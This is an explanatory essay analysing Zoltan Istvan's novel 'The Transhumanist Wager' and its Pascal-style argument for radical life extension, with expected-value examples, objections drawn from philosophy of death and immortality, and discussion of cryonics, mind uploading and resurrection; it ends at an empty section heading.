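# Zoltan Istvan's Transhumanist Wager: a Pascal-style argument for life extension

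## The novel and the argument it borrows from Pascal

Zoltan Istvan, an American writer and former journalist, argues that anyone who loves life ought to use science to try to escape death. Doing nothing does not improve a person's odds of living forever, so in his view it is rational to try.

He calls this choice the Transhumanist Wager, and in 2013 he self-published a novel built around it, "The Transhumanist Wager". Transhumanism is the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Many transhumanists hope for radical life extension, meaning a healthy life far longer than the present maximum, perhaps without limit. Istvan presents the case for it as a bet, much like Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God because the possible gain is infinite and the stake finite.

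### How Istvan came to write it

Istvan studied philosophy and religion at Columbia University, where a class reading introduced him to cryonics, preserving a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. His sense of urgency about extending life came later, from reporting in war zones. In *Death is Not Destiny*, Istvan (2013) recalls almost stepping on a landmine in Vietnam's demilitarised zone while filming a story about people who dig up bombs. He writes that moments like that convinced him that human life should go on indefinitely, "at any cost".

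On his web page about the novel, *The Transhumanist Wager*, Istvan says he made the first notes for its philosophy in October 2006, in a journal he kept in Costa Rica, and that he wrote 23 drafts. According to the blurb on Barnes & Noble's *The Transhumanist Wager* page, more than 500 publishers and literary agents scorned the book. He published it on Amazon on 30 March 2013, his fortieth birthday.

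Most claims about the novel's reach come from Istvan himself. He reports that it topped Amazon's philosophy list in May 2013, that it won a visionary fiction prize at the International Book Awards a year later, and that dozens of high schools and colleges now teach it. He also says it reached fifth place among all Amazon books in October 2014, with nearly 20,000 downloads in 24 hours. One day's downloads are weak evidence of lasting readership, but the book did launch Istvan's career as a public speaker for transhumanism.

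### The story

A reviewer for the New York Journal of Books called *The Transhumanist Wager* a "thinly disguised autobiography", and the early chapters fit that description. The hero, Jethro Knights, studies philosophy, then sails alone around the world and reports from conflict zones, as Istvan did. In a review for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the transhumanist writer Gennady Stolyarov recounts how Jethro steps on a mine that turns out to be defective. Jethro has already worked out a philosophy, Teleological Egocentric Functionalism (TEF), which makes securing one's own immortality the most important and urgent goal.

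In Kashmir, Jethro falls in love with Zoe Bach, a trauma surgeon who believes in an afterlife. She also wants to live forever, but she is in less of a hurry. In his review, *The Transhumanist Wager and the terrifying struggle for the future*, the transhumanist Giulio Prisco explains that she expects some far-future science to be able to resurrect the dead. Jethro thinks she may be right but still regards the idea as a distraction.

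Back in the United States, during a deep recession, Jethro founds an activist group called Transhuman Citizen. His enemy is Reverend Belinas, who passes for a moral leader while secretly hiring thugs to murder scientists. Stolyarov's *The Businessman as Radical Revolutionary in Zoltan Istvan’s “The Transhumanist Wager”* gives the fullest account of what follows. Belinas turns politicians against transhumanist research, and the government cracks down on it with prohibitions and force. Belinas's men murder Zoe, by then Jethro's wife, and their unborn child.

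Frederich Vilimich, a Russian oil tycoon whose own wife and son were killed by terrorists, comes to the rescue. He offers Jethro billions to work on bringing back the dead. Jethro refuses because he thinks keeping living people alive is a far nearer goal. Four days later, Vilimich gives him 10 billion dollars anyway, without conditions. The characters disagree about where to place the bet. Zoe can wait because she thinks death may be reversible or survivable. Vilimich has nothing left to protect and wants the long shot, while Jethro bets everything on not dying.

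Jethro uses the money to build Transhumania, a floating city in international waters meant for about 10,000 scientists and their families. Pay is lavish and research is free of outside regulation, but Stolyarov points out that every resident scientist must accept the principles of TEF, and that Jethro expels anyone who misses their targets. After about five years, the scientists announce a breakthrough that puts indefinite lifespans within reach. Belinas has Jethro kidnapped and tortured, and dies when Jethro's side strikes back. The world's navies then attack the city together, but Transhumania's hackers sabotage their missile guidance, and the fleets largely destroy one another.

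Jethro goes beyond self-defence and destroys the world's chief religious and political monuments, including the Vatican. He abolishes sovereign nations and rules the planet as a dictator to advance research. By the end he has been cryonically frozen and revived, and science seems to have beaten disease and death. Istvan leaves open whether science can also bring back people who died long ago, as Vilimich hoped.

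### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) was a French mathematician and a pioneer of probability theory. His wager comes from the *Pensées*, an unfinished collection of notes. Earlier philosophers had tried to prove that God exists. In *The Wager*, Pascal concedes that "Reason can decide nothing here" and asks which way a sensible gambler should bet. He argues that everyone has to bet: "you must wager. It is not optional." A person who puts off the religious life is living without it in the meantime, which already counts as a bet against God.

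In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal’s Wager*, Alan Hájek separates several arguments that run together in the passage. The first is a dominance argument. One act dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever is true, and better in at least one case. If God exists, those who wagered for God gain everything and those who wagered against end in misery. If God does not exist, neither group's situation changes. So one should wager for God, and it seems unnecessary to ask how likely God is to exist.

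Pascal has an imaginary opponent object that "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life requires giving up time and worldly pleasures, and the believer gets nothing in return if there is no God. In that case the unbeliever is better off, so the dominance argument fails. Pascal now has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, and he needs probabilities to do that.

The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*, Paul Saka explains it with a lottery of 100 tickets at $1 each and a single prize of $1,000. A ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of netting $999 and a 99 in 100 chance of losing $1, so its expected value is 0.01 × 999 − 0.99 × 1 = $9. Not playing is worth $0, so it is rational to play.

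Pascal does the same sum with lives. Suppose that God is as likely to exist as not, and that wagering for God costs one life, the worldly one. If the prize were two lives, the bet would break even, since ½ × 2 − 1 = 0. With three lives to win it becomes a good bet, worth half a life on average. But the prize on offer is an eternity of happiness, and once the prize is infinite the assumption of even odds stops mattering. Hájek sets out the final argument in a table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite values:

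| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The expected values are then:

- Wager for God: ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞
- Wager against God: f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite

A bet that stakes c for a probability p of winning V is worth taking when p × V is greater than c, which is the same as V being greater than c/p. If the stake is 1 and the chance is one in a million, the prize has to exceed a million. Any finite prize falls short if the chance is small enough. But when c is finite, c/p is also finite for every p above zero, so an infinite prize always exceeds it. That is why it matters so much to Pascal that "what you stake is finite".

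The argument fails when the probability of God is exactly zero. On the usual convention that ∞ × 0 = 0, a strict atheist has only f₁ and f₃ to compare, and nothing in the argument makes f₁ larger. At the end of the passage, Pascal promises that the believer will also "gain in this life" by becoming honest, humble and a sincere friend. If that were true, wagering for God would be better whether or not God exists, which would restore the dominance argument. But this is a claim about how pleasant the religious life is, and Saka points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some atheists are happy hedonists and some believers are miserable puritans.

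A dominance argument doesn't need probabilities as long as the bettor gives up nothing by betting. An expected-value argument can justify any finite sacrifice, but it depends heavily on the size of the prize. Istvan's short statement of his wager specifies neither a probability nor what the bettor gives up, so it is unclear which kind of argument he is making.

### Objections to Pascal

The wager is famous, but Leben writes in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that strong objections have led mainstream philosophers largely to disregard it. Some of these objections concern infinity. Any chance above zero of an infinite prize has the same infinite expected value as a certainty of it. If someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads, the expected value is ½ × ∞ plus something finite, which is still ∞. Hájek goes further in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguing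 that a person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger still has some small chance of ending up a believer, so going for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. By this arithmetic, wagering for God is no better than doing anything else. Defenders can patch the argument, for instance by ranking infinite prospects by the probability of winning the prize, but this adds a rule that Pascal did not state.

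The best-known objection is the many-gods objection. Pascal's table has one column for God, by which he means the Catholic God, and one for no God. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Suppose there are two possible gods, each of whom gives infinite reward to their own worshippers and infinite punishment to the other's. Worshipping either one then has an expected value of ∞ × p − ∞ × q, where p and q are the probabilities of the two gods. Since ∞ − ∞ has no defined value, the calculation gives no reason to choose either one. Some other possible gods would reverse the wager. The philosopher Michael Martin imagined one who rewards people for staying sceptical when the evidence is lacking and punishes those who took up religion out of self-interest.

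Pascal's defenders mostly reply that these gods are not equally likely. George Schlesinger proposed that when several bets all have infinite expected value, one should take the most probable, and Jeff Jordan suggested setting aside gods with no tradition behind them. James Franklin argued that Pascal was addressing worldly Parisians of 1660, for whom Catholicism and atheism were the only live options. Saka answers that educated Parisians knew about Islam, Protestantism and the pagan religions of Greece and Rome. Schlesinger's rule is the more promising reply, but it makes the choice of god depend on evidence about which god is most likely to exist, and Pascal began by saying that reason could not settle such things.

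The remaining classic objection is that nobody can believe something just by deciding to. In Saka's example, most people could not sincerely believe that the sky is green even if they were offered $1,000 to do so. Pascal's imaginary opponent makes the same protest, that he is "so made that I cannot believe", and Pascal tells him to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows. Saka thinks this is a fair answer, since people choose many things, such as becoming a doctor, that they can bring about only through indirect steps that may fail. Critics can still doubt that the method works, or object to talking oneself into a belief for a reward. The objection is much weaker against Istvan, because he asks people to pursue and support research, which they can do at will even if they think it will probably fail.

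## Istvan's case for putting survival first

On his web page about the novel, Istvan states the wager in one short paragraph. It has four steps:

1. A reasoning person who loves and values life will want to live as long as possible, and so will want to be immortal.
2. Nobody can know whether they will be immortal once they die.
3. Everyone seems bound to die someday, and may then cease to exist, so doing nothing does not improve the odds of immortality.
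4. The most logical course is therefore to do something "scientifically constructive" towards immortality before dying.

The argument applies only to people who love life, and gives those who are indifferent to living no reason to change their minds. It is compatible with religious belief because step 2 does not deny an afterlife. A believer who thinks heaven is likely can still accept that nobody knows for sure.

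Step 1 may seem too strong, since a person can love life without wanting it to last forever. Istvan put the point more carefully in a 2015 column, quoted by Benedikter, Siepmann and McIntosh in *Zoltan Istvan’s “Teleological Egocentric Functionalism”*. He says there that transhumanists do not necessarily want to live forever, but want to control their own deaths instead of leaving them to cancer, ageing or a car accident. Many more people would accept that, and the rest of the argument still works, because ageing eventually removes that control from everyone.

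Besides the first three steps, Step 4 relies on the premises that scientific effort can improve the odds and that the improvement is worth the cost. Istvan supplies the first premise separately, writing that researchers know indefinite life is only decades away. The cost hardly matters in this version, because a person could do "something" by giving a few dollars to a laboratory.

### Stronger versions of the wager

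Elsewhere Istvan asks for much more. In his 2013 essay about the novel, he describes a choice between dying eventually and trying to live indefinitely, and says those who try should start immediately and use every tool of science. In the novel, Jethro says that people who love life will safeguard, extend and improve it for as long as possible, and that any other choice is "a betrayal of that life". *A muscular new kid on the block*, a 2013 post on the futurist David Wood's blog dw2, quotes Jethro calling this "a historic choice" that every man and woman must make. In a 2014 speech, Istvan called refusing the wager irrational and borderline suicidal. More recently, in *How to bring back the dead*, he wrote that if science can overcome death, doing so should be "the primary goal and direction of one's life".

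Doing something about death is very different from making its defeat the main goal of one's life. Buying a smoke alarm is rational, but few people would organise their lives around preventing house fires. The stronger versions of the wager need a reason why survival should come before everything else.

The best reason to put survival first is that death ends every other good a person could have, at least if there is no afterlife. Someone who loses a job or a leg still has other things to live for. Someone who cares most about painting must be alive to paint, and can also put it off. If they spend thirty years helping to defeat ageing and succeed, they will have plenty of time to paint afterwards, but if they paint first, they may die before the research is finished.

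This works for goods that people have to be alive to enjoy. But parents also want their children to do well after they are gone, and a parent who would die to save a child understands what death is. Putting survival first even then means assuming that what happens to oneself matters more than what happens to anyone else. Istvan builds that premise into Jethro's philosophy, but it is not part of the wager.

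### Teleological Egocentric Functionalism

Jethro explains the name of his philosophy, one word at a time, to an audience of fellow transhumanists in a passage that Stolyarov quotes.

"Teleological" means directed towards a purpose or end. Jethro says that it is every advanced individual's "inherent design and desired destiny to evolve". In *Transhumanism and Our Outdated Biology*, a 2016 HuffPost essay adapted from the novel, Istvan argues that human instincts are tens of thousands of years out of date and that the body is mediocre. Rats have a better sense of smell, pigeons see more sharply, and computers already beat people at chess and Go. He concludes that people should take over their own evolution and eventually replace flesh and bone with synthetic materials. But biological evolution has no goal, so this "destiny" is a value judgement. The wager doesn't support it, because someone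 could want to live for a thousand years in an ordinary human body.

Under TEF, people should secure immortality even if it makes them nonhuman. Armstrong (2013), a transhumanist, describes the aim in *Book Review* as continuity of consciousness, first in the body and later in some sturdier medium. This assumes that the nonhuman being would still be the same person, because if it were only a copy, the person who made the bet would have lost.

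The word "egocentric" adds the missing premise about whose life matters. Jethro says that the philosophy rests on selfish individual desires, which are "of the foremost importance". He adds that a transhumanist "has no immediate concern for others", but this doesn't rule out love or friendship. Benedikter and colleagues explain that a transhumanist still depends on other people's knowledge and inspiration, and can be happy in their company. Other people therefore matter because of what they contribute to the transhumanist's own life. Stolyarov notes in his review for IEET that Jethro would be ready to sacrifice even those closest to him for his goal, although Jethro dismisses the scenario as contrived.

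"Functional" means that the philosophy will be "rational and consequential", not fair, humanitarian or altruistic. Jethro's functionalism is roughly the view that everything should be judged by its results. It is unrelated to functionalism in the philosophy of mind, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. When Jethro hires scientists for Transhumania, he considers only whether they are useful. He doesn't care about their colour, sex, disabilities or criminal records, and he offers no welfare or workers' compensation.

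In the novel, someone who lives fully by this philosophy is an "omnipotender". An omnipotender strives for as much power and advancement as possible, and begins by trying to escape biological death and reach a "permanent sentience". Power helps with survival because curing ageing would not protect anyone from wars, accidents or hostile governments, and a more powerful person can deal with more of these threats. Stolyarov quotes a line from the novel saying that everyone secretly wants "a place of true power and security" that the world cannot snatch away.

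This explains why a person who wants to survive should also want some power, but not why they should want all of it or want it for its own sake. In his IEET review, Stolyarov also finds it unclear whether "power" means the ability to achieve one's aims or control over other people. The desire to survive is a reason to seek the first kind of power, but it is a reason to seek the second only when other people are a threat.

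### The Three Laws of Transhumanism

Istvan condenses TEF into three ranked rules:

1. A transhumanist must safeguard their own existence above all else.
2. A transhumanist must strive for omnipotence as quickly as possible, unless this conflicts with the First Law.
3. A transhumanist must safeguard value in the universe, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

These rules are a fictional character's creed, but Istvan has also promoted them himself. Redding (2014) reports in *Relational Transhumanism* that Istvan published them in an article as ethics that transhumanists should follow and that an artificial intelligence would embrace.

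The ranking is strict, so gaining power never justifies breaking the First Law, and doing good for the rest of the universe never justifies breaking either of the first two. Suppose a scientist can test on herself a brain implant that would make her far more capable but has a 5 per cent chance of killing her. The Second Law favours the experiment, but the First Law seems to forbid it, so she should refuse.

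But refusing is also risky, because she is ageing. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of living until science can cure ageing, and that the implant, if she survives it, would raise this to 40 per cent. Her overall chance with the implant is 0.95 × 0.40 = 38 per cent, nearly double her chance without it, so under the First Law she should take part in the experiment. If the implant would raise her chance only to 21 per cent, her overall chance would be 0.95 × 0.21 = 19.95 per cent, slightly worse than if she refused. She should then turn it down, however much power it would bring. This holds even if the results would save thousands of strangers, because their lives count only under the Third Law.

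The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two meanings of "safeguard". If it means avoiding immediate danger, an ageing person could never try a risky treatment, which would defeat the purpose of the wager. The First Law makes more sense if it tells people to maximise their chance of surviving in the long run. But almost everything a person does affects that chance a little, so the First Law would settle nearly every decision and the other two laws would only break ties. A transhumanist could not cross a road to see a friend unless the trip improved their odds of survival. Jethro doesn't live like this. He goes on a solo voyage and reports on wars, and in the excerpt in Indies Unlimited's *Sneak Peek* (2013) a seventy-foot wave is about to kill him.

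One of Istvan's own arguments creates another problem for the Second Law. Benedikter and colleagues quote another of his 2015 columns, where he argues that "Achieving omnipotence is literally the act of suicide". He reasons that a conscious mind has to make choices, and an all-powerful being would have none left to make. If he is right, the First Law forbids transhumanists from reaching the Second Law's goal of omnipotence, though they could still seek more power.

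### How Istvan gets from survival to force

Istvan says that ending death is the most urgent goal for society as well as for each person, but the wager is about what an individual should do for their own sake. The simplest link between the two is that a treatment that stops one person ageing can probably stop others too, so even selfish people have a reason to fund the research together.

He then turns to people who stand in the way. On his web page, he writes that under TEF any opposition that directly interferes with a transhumanist's pursuit of "ongoing sentience" is an act of aggression and "criminal manslaughter", and that transhumanists must protect their goals "via any means necessary". The argument seems to run as follows:

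1. Nothing matters more to a person than their own survival.
2. Science could give people alive today an indefinite lifespan.
3. Anyone who blocks the research will therefore cause deaths that it would have prevented.
4. Causing those deaths is manslaughter, an unlawful killing without the intent that makes it murder.
5. People may defend themselves against this by any means necessary.

Armstrong explains that even a delay would matter because transhumanists hope to survive until the next breakthrough, which might keep them alive until the one after that. A person who dies a year too early gets nothing from the later discoveries. Istvan wrote in a 2015 column on transhumanists and death that about 150,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. At that rate, about 55 million people die each year. If a cure would save even half of them, delaying it by a year would lead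 to more than 27 million deaths.

Step 3 requires the research to succeed in time for the people in question. Murdering a scientist and voting against a research grant might both delay a cure, but nobody could identify a particular person whom the vote had killed. Step 4 requires a moral rule against causing other people's deaths, which is awkward for an egoist. If Jethro owes other people no immediate concern, it is hard to see why they owe him any. The wager can show that he has an interest in stopping his opponents, but not that they are wronging him.

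Step 5 goes beyond the usual principle of self-defence, which allows only force that is necessary and proportionate to the threat. Istvan still requires force to be necessary, but not proportionate. The words "above all else" in the First Law would justify dropping proportionality, but the wager alone would not. Force also has to improve the transhumanist's own chance of survival, which starting a war could reduce.

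In the novel, violence is not Jethro's first resort. He says of Transhumania's opponents, "We want to teach the people of the outside world, not destroy them". He promises to try to settle disputes peacefully, while keeping the most powerful weapons and using military force against enemies. Armstrong stresses that governments in the story are already imprisoning and killing transhumanists, and says that in normal times transhumanists would not act as Jethro does. In those circumstances, ordinary self-defence would justify some of what he does, even without the wager.

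### Istvan's answer to Pascal

Istvan learned about Pascal's wager at a Catholic grade school and admired its logic. After he became an agnostic, he came to see it as the "antithesis" of his own philosophy. Pascal tells people to prepare for what comes after death. Istvan tells them to avoid dying instead, arguing that if they succeed, they no longer need to worry about an afterlife and Pascal's wager becomes obsolete.

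Radical life extension would give people much longer to decide whether to believe in God, but they would still have reason to consider the question unless death became impossible. A person who never ages can still die in a fire or a plane crash, and Pascal's argument needs only a small chance of an infinite reward after death.

Istvan also admits that technology could make his wager "unworkable". Some transhumanists hope for quantum archaeology, which would use enormous computing power to work out the exact structure of a person's body shortly before death, and then print a living copy. Istvan doesn't believe in it, "Not yet, at least", but he asks why he should devote his life to avoiding death if people in the next century could bring him back. Zoe takes much the same view in the novel. Istvan's wager is therefore urgent only if death is permanent, or at least if it is too risky to assume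 otherwise.

### What Istvan asks people to do

Most people cannot research ageing themselves, so for them doing something "scientifically constructive" mostly means donating to research, voting for it or persuading others to support it. Istvan chose politics: in November 2014 he founded the Transhumanist Party in the United States and prepared to run for president in 2016, with the promise "If you want to live forever, vote for me". Benedikter and colleagues report his view that moving 20 per cent of the defence budget into longevity science would soon bring great progress towards defeating death.

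He also tries to win over religious people, whom Jethro treats as enemies. He tells Christian friends that a longer life would give missionaries more time to spread their message and save more people. They can accept this argument without accepting TEF or even putting their own survival first.

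## Whether the odds and payoffs support the wager

Istvan's wager has the same form as Pascal's, but the terms of the bet are different.

| | Pascal's wager | Transhumanist Wager |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Live as a believer until belief follows | Do something "scientifically constructive" towards ending death |
| Payoff | An eternity of happiness | A much longer life, perhaps an endless one |
| Probability | Any chance above zero that God exists | Istvan gives no figure, and it depends partly on what people do |
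| Cost | Time and worldly pleasures | Anything from a few dollars to a whole career |
| Evidence available | None that could settle the matter, according to Pascal | Medicine's record so far, and continuing research on ageing |

Pascal's bettor cannot affect whether God exists, but a person who makes Istvan's bet is trying to bring about the outcome they are betting on. People who refuse the bet may benefit too, since researchers who cure ageing will presumably treat patients who never funded the research. The bet should therefore be judged by how much a person's effort adds to their own chance of benefiting. That increase may be tiny even if science is very likely to succeed.

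### How much effort is justified

Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose that success means 1,000 extra years of life, and that one person's effort raises their chance of success by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. The expected gain is:

0.00001 × 1,000 years = 0.01 years, or about 3.7 days

An effort that raises a person's chance of gaining 1,000 years of life by 0.001 percentage points is worth giving up a day for, but not five years. To justify five years, it would have to raise the chance by 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5 percentage points, which is 500 times as much. Few people could expect to make that much difference to whether science defeats ageing in time for them.

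This calculation counts every year of effort as a year lost. But a biologist who enjoys studying ageing gives up little by making it her career, so a tiny improvement in her odds may be enough to justify it. Someone who had to leave a job they love would give up much more for the same improvement.

This test also applies to the undemanding version of the wager, in which people only have to do "something". If a $10 donation raises the donor's chance by one in 10 billion, it adds about three seconds of expected life, which is less time than most people need to earn $10.

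Counting other people would change the answer. If the cure would also give 1,000 years to a billion others, and the $10 raises everyone's chance by the same amount, the expected gain is 100 years of life. But an egocentric agent can value other people's survival only as a means to the agent's own, so under TEF Jethro has to ignore almost all of this gain. An altruist has a far stronger reason than Jethro to support the research, but would also have to compare it with other ways of saving lives.

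### What an infinite payoff would change

If the payoff were infinite, any rise in its probability would justify any finite amount of effort or sacrifice. But a cure for ageing would not provide an infinite payoff by itself. Suppose a person who never ages still has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying in an accident or a war. On average they will live for another 1,000 years, and their chance of living forever is zero. An endless life is possible only if the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero, which may be why Jethro wants so much power.

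Someone could still insist on a small chance of a truly endless life, but the wager would then have the same problem as Pascal's, where tossing a coin to decide has the same infinite expected value as wagering for God outright. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, calls such gambles mixed strategies and argues that because of them, Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if all his premises are true. If every act has the same infinite expected value, "all practical reasoning turns out to be useless".

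Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager*, replies that people can't escape the wager by leaving the choice to chance. A ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $500 is worth $50 before the draw, but nothing once it has lost. Likewise, someone who resolves to believe only if a die lands on six, and rolls another number, faces the same choice again and has the same reason to roll. They should expect to roll a six eventually, so they might as well start believing now.

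Monton admits that this leaves two other problems unsolved, and both are serious for Istvan. One is that delay does not reduce the wager's expected value. A person who plans to start believing in God in 50 years has some chance of living that long, so the plan has infinite expected value. Likewise, a plan to start fighting death in 50 years would be worth as much as starting today. The wager would then lose its urgency, and Jethro's strategy would be no better than that of Zoe, who is in less of a hurry.

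Another problem with Pascal's wager is that people may end up believing in God without trying to. Similarly, people who do nothing about ageing may live to see others cure it. If an endless life has infinite value, then doing nothing also has infinite expected value.

The simplest repair Hájek considers is to replace Pascal's infinite reward with a finite one large enough to justify the bet even for the most sceptical person who gives God some definite chance of existing. He thinks this would not satisfy Pascal, because any finite reward could be bettered and Pascal's salvation has to be the best possible thing. Istvan can accept that 2,000 years of life would be better than 1,000. But he can't make the reward as large as his argument needs, because how long people would live without ageing is a question of fact, and a finite payoff again limits how much effort the wager can justify.

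### Whether acting improves the odds

The calculation so far assumes that effort helps. The philosopher John Messerly (2014) questions this in *The Transhumanist Wager: Can We and Should We Defeat Death?*, where he compares Istvan's bet with Pascal's and with a bet on cryonics. He raises the many-gods objection against Pascal, adding that Christianity alone has about 41,000 sects. He then applies the objection to Istvan, since some god might think it arrogant to try to defeat death and favour people who do nothing, while another might favour those who try.

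The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out that the objection works with any rival source of infinite reward, not just gods, and even with a "supreme pleasure machine" that rewards people whatever they believe. A transhumanist who claims an infinite payoff therefore has to compare it with every other imaginable infinite payoff. One who claims only extra years can reply that there is no more evidence for gods who punish medical research than for gods who reward it, so the possibility of such gods gives no reason to expect research to do worse than inaction.

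Messerly concludes that nobody knows enough about the ultimate nature of reality for any of the three wagers to be convincing. He still recommends Istvan's, citing the history of disease. People could pray for a cure or look for one, and modern medicine nearly doubled the human lifespan in a century, while prayer, in his view, made no difference.

This is good evidence that research can keep people alive longer, but weaker evidence that it can defeat ageing, because much of the increase in average lifespan came from preventing deaths in childhood. The gains also came from many people's combined work, and patients who had never supported medical research benefited from antibiotics as much as anyone. Messerly himself predicts that when a pill that stops ageing reaches the local pharmacy, it will be popular and nobody will need a wager. A selfish person could take that as a reason to wait for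 the pill. Some efforts might even lower the odds of success, as several transhumanists fear Jethro's militancy would.

Cryonics avoids part of this problem, because people who pay for their own preservation directly affect their own chances. Messerly says patients might wake in a wonderful world, never wake, or wake among beings who torture them forever. He advises buying a policy if it raises the chance of a good revival and the buyer wants a blissful immortality and can afford it. He thinks it probably raises that chance, since he trusts future humans more than unseen gods.

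The Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* scores four outcomes. Choosing preservation scores +1 if revival works and −0.5 if it fails, since the person dies anyway and has wasted the money. Refusing preservation scores −1 if revival would have worked and 0 if it would have failed. The totals are +0.5 for preservation and −1 for refusal, so preservation seems to win easily.

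But adding the scores without weighting them treats success and failure as equally likely. If p is the probability of revival, preservation is worth p − 0.5 × (1 − p) and refusing it is worth −p, so preservation is the better bet only if p is above 20 per cent. Nobody has revived any of the roughly 500 people in storage, and the Prindle Institute puts the price at between $48,000 and $200,000. Someone who thought the chance was 5 per cent should keep the money, unless they valued revival much more highly, or the fee much less, than these scores imply.

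### Whether a longer life is worth wanting

The wager's first premise is that a reasoning person who loves life will want as much of it as possible. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus disagrees in his *Letter to Menoeceus*. He argues that good and evil require awareness and death ends all awareness, so death can't be bad for the person who has died. In his view, understanding this makes a mortal life enjoyable by removing "the yearning after immortality". He compares life to food, where a wise person chooses the most pleasant meal and not simply the largest.

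Nagel (1970), in *Death*, answers that something can be bad for people without their noticing it. He imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him as contented as a baby. The man doesn't mind his condition, but he has suffered a terrible misfortune because of what he has lost. Death is bad in the same way, since it deprives people of the good things they would have had if they had lived. Nagel also thinks more life is better than less, other things being equal.

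Nagel sees a more serious difficulty in deciding which lost possibilities count. Most people think it was tragic that Keats died at 25, but not that Tolstoy died at 82. Perhaps death in old age is no misfortune for a human being, just as blindness is no misfortune for a mole. Nagel doubts this, because people experience their own future as open-ended, and a loss is still a loss even if everybody suffers it. Progress in extending life would strengthen his case, since death at 82 would then deprive people of years they could really have had.

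Nagel's argument supports the desire for a longer life, but an endless one might still be unbearable. Bernard Williams argued this in *The Makropulos Case*, an essay about a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir of life. She has been 42 years old for three centuries, and has grown so bored and indifferent that she refuses another dose. Williams agreed that death is normally an evil for people who still have things they want to do. But he thought a person whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of experiences that mattered to them. If their character kept changing, it would be unclear why they should care now about the life of the person they would become.

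The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures exhaust themselves but others are repeatable. A person may want to climb a particular mountain only once, but can enjoy good meals or music again and again. His argument requires that people space these pleasures out rather than repeat them obsessively (Against Professional Philosophy, 2020). In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish different kinds of immortality and boredom, and argue that immortality need not be boring on several versions of each.

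A. G. Gorman takes a position between them, arguing that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That would be a strong objection to betting on irreversible immortality. Istvan's wager doesn't have to be that bet, since he says transhumanists want control over when they die. In GetPodcast's *We should want immortality*, Fischer likewise prefers radical life extension to true immortality because people could still choose to die.

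If people can stop living when they have had enough, boredom reduces the payoff without turning it into a loss. In the earlier example, someone who tired of life after 300 extra years would have an expected gain of about 1.1 days instead of 3.7. The greater danger is a future they can't leave, such as the one with torturers in Messerly's cryonics wager.

### A wager against mind uploading

A wager can also give transhumanists a reason against the technology they hope will save them. In *Zoe Bach's 'Quantum Zen' as a 'Third Way' scientific religion*, Prisco (2013) quotes a passage from the novel in which Jethro decides that longer-lived bodies are "not a long-term solution". He would rather move human consciousness into computers, which could last indefinitely with proper maintenance.

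The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks uploading one's mind to a computer would be irrational. Levy (2011) explains in *Searle's wager* that Agar starts from John Searle's argument that machines cannot think. If Searle is right, uploading might leave a computer that behaves like the person but has no mind, and the person would be dead. Agar accepts that Searle's argument is controversial, but claims that nobody should upload if there is any chance that it means death.

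Levy replies that this principle cannot guide anyone because too many actions might lead to death. A person who refused every risk of death could not travel or have surgery, and staying at home carries risks too. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes.

His first reply defeats Agar's principle, but it doesn't show that uploading is a good bet. That depends on the alternative. For someone with a week to live, even a 10 per cent chance of surviving as an upload might be worth taking. A healthy person of 30 would be risking decades of life, and could wait for better evidence. If medicine could already stop the body ageing, they would have even more to lose. So a transhumanist who wants above all to survive may have good reason to upload late in life but not early.

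### Whether resurrection would make the wager pointless

In *How to bring back the dead*, an essay he wrote as a graduate student at Oxford, Istvan admits that technological resurrection would make his wager "unworkable". The *Oxford & Philosophy* page on his website gives his years at Oxford as 2021 to 2024.

Istvan says that supporters of quantum archaeology count on computer chips improving at their historic rate for another hundred years. The method also requires a deterministic universe, in which the present state of things fixes the past, and he admits that quantum theory makes this unlikely. He cites the computer scientist Mike Perry, who claims that the data on everyone who ever lived would fit in a databank covering nine square miles. But someone would first have to recover the data, and in *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, Perry says that the uncertainty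 principle of quantum mechanics seems to "throw a lot of cold water" on reconstructing the past.

Even a perfect reconstruction might not be the same person. Istvan worries that dictators could print armies of clones of themselves. If the machine can print a thousand copies of a dictator, they can't all be the original, and it is hard to see why a single copy would be.

Suppose, however, that resurrection really would bring a person back, and that it has probability q. Avoiding death now still matters in the cases where resurrection would not happen, so the wager's expected gain is multiplied by 1 − q. The 3.7 days in the earlier example become about 3.6 if the chance of resurrection is 1 per cent, and about 1.8 if it is 50 per cent. The gain disappears only if resurrection is certain, so Istvan concedes too much when he says that technology "could" bring him back.

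He has sometimes sounded more confident about resurrection. In Merion West's *Death Is Not Inevitable*, he says he would be very surprised if a superintelligent AI a thousand years from now could not "recreate everything". He also puts the chance that people live in a simulation at about 50 per cent, and says this would "defeat the idea of death as well". The more certain he is of either idea, the less reason he has to put the fight against death first. But when someone tells Jethro after Zoe's death that he could find her again someday, he rejects the idea because it is too far off and requires "far too much hope".

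## The dispute among transhumanists

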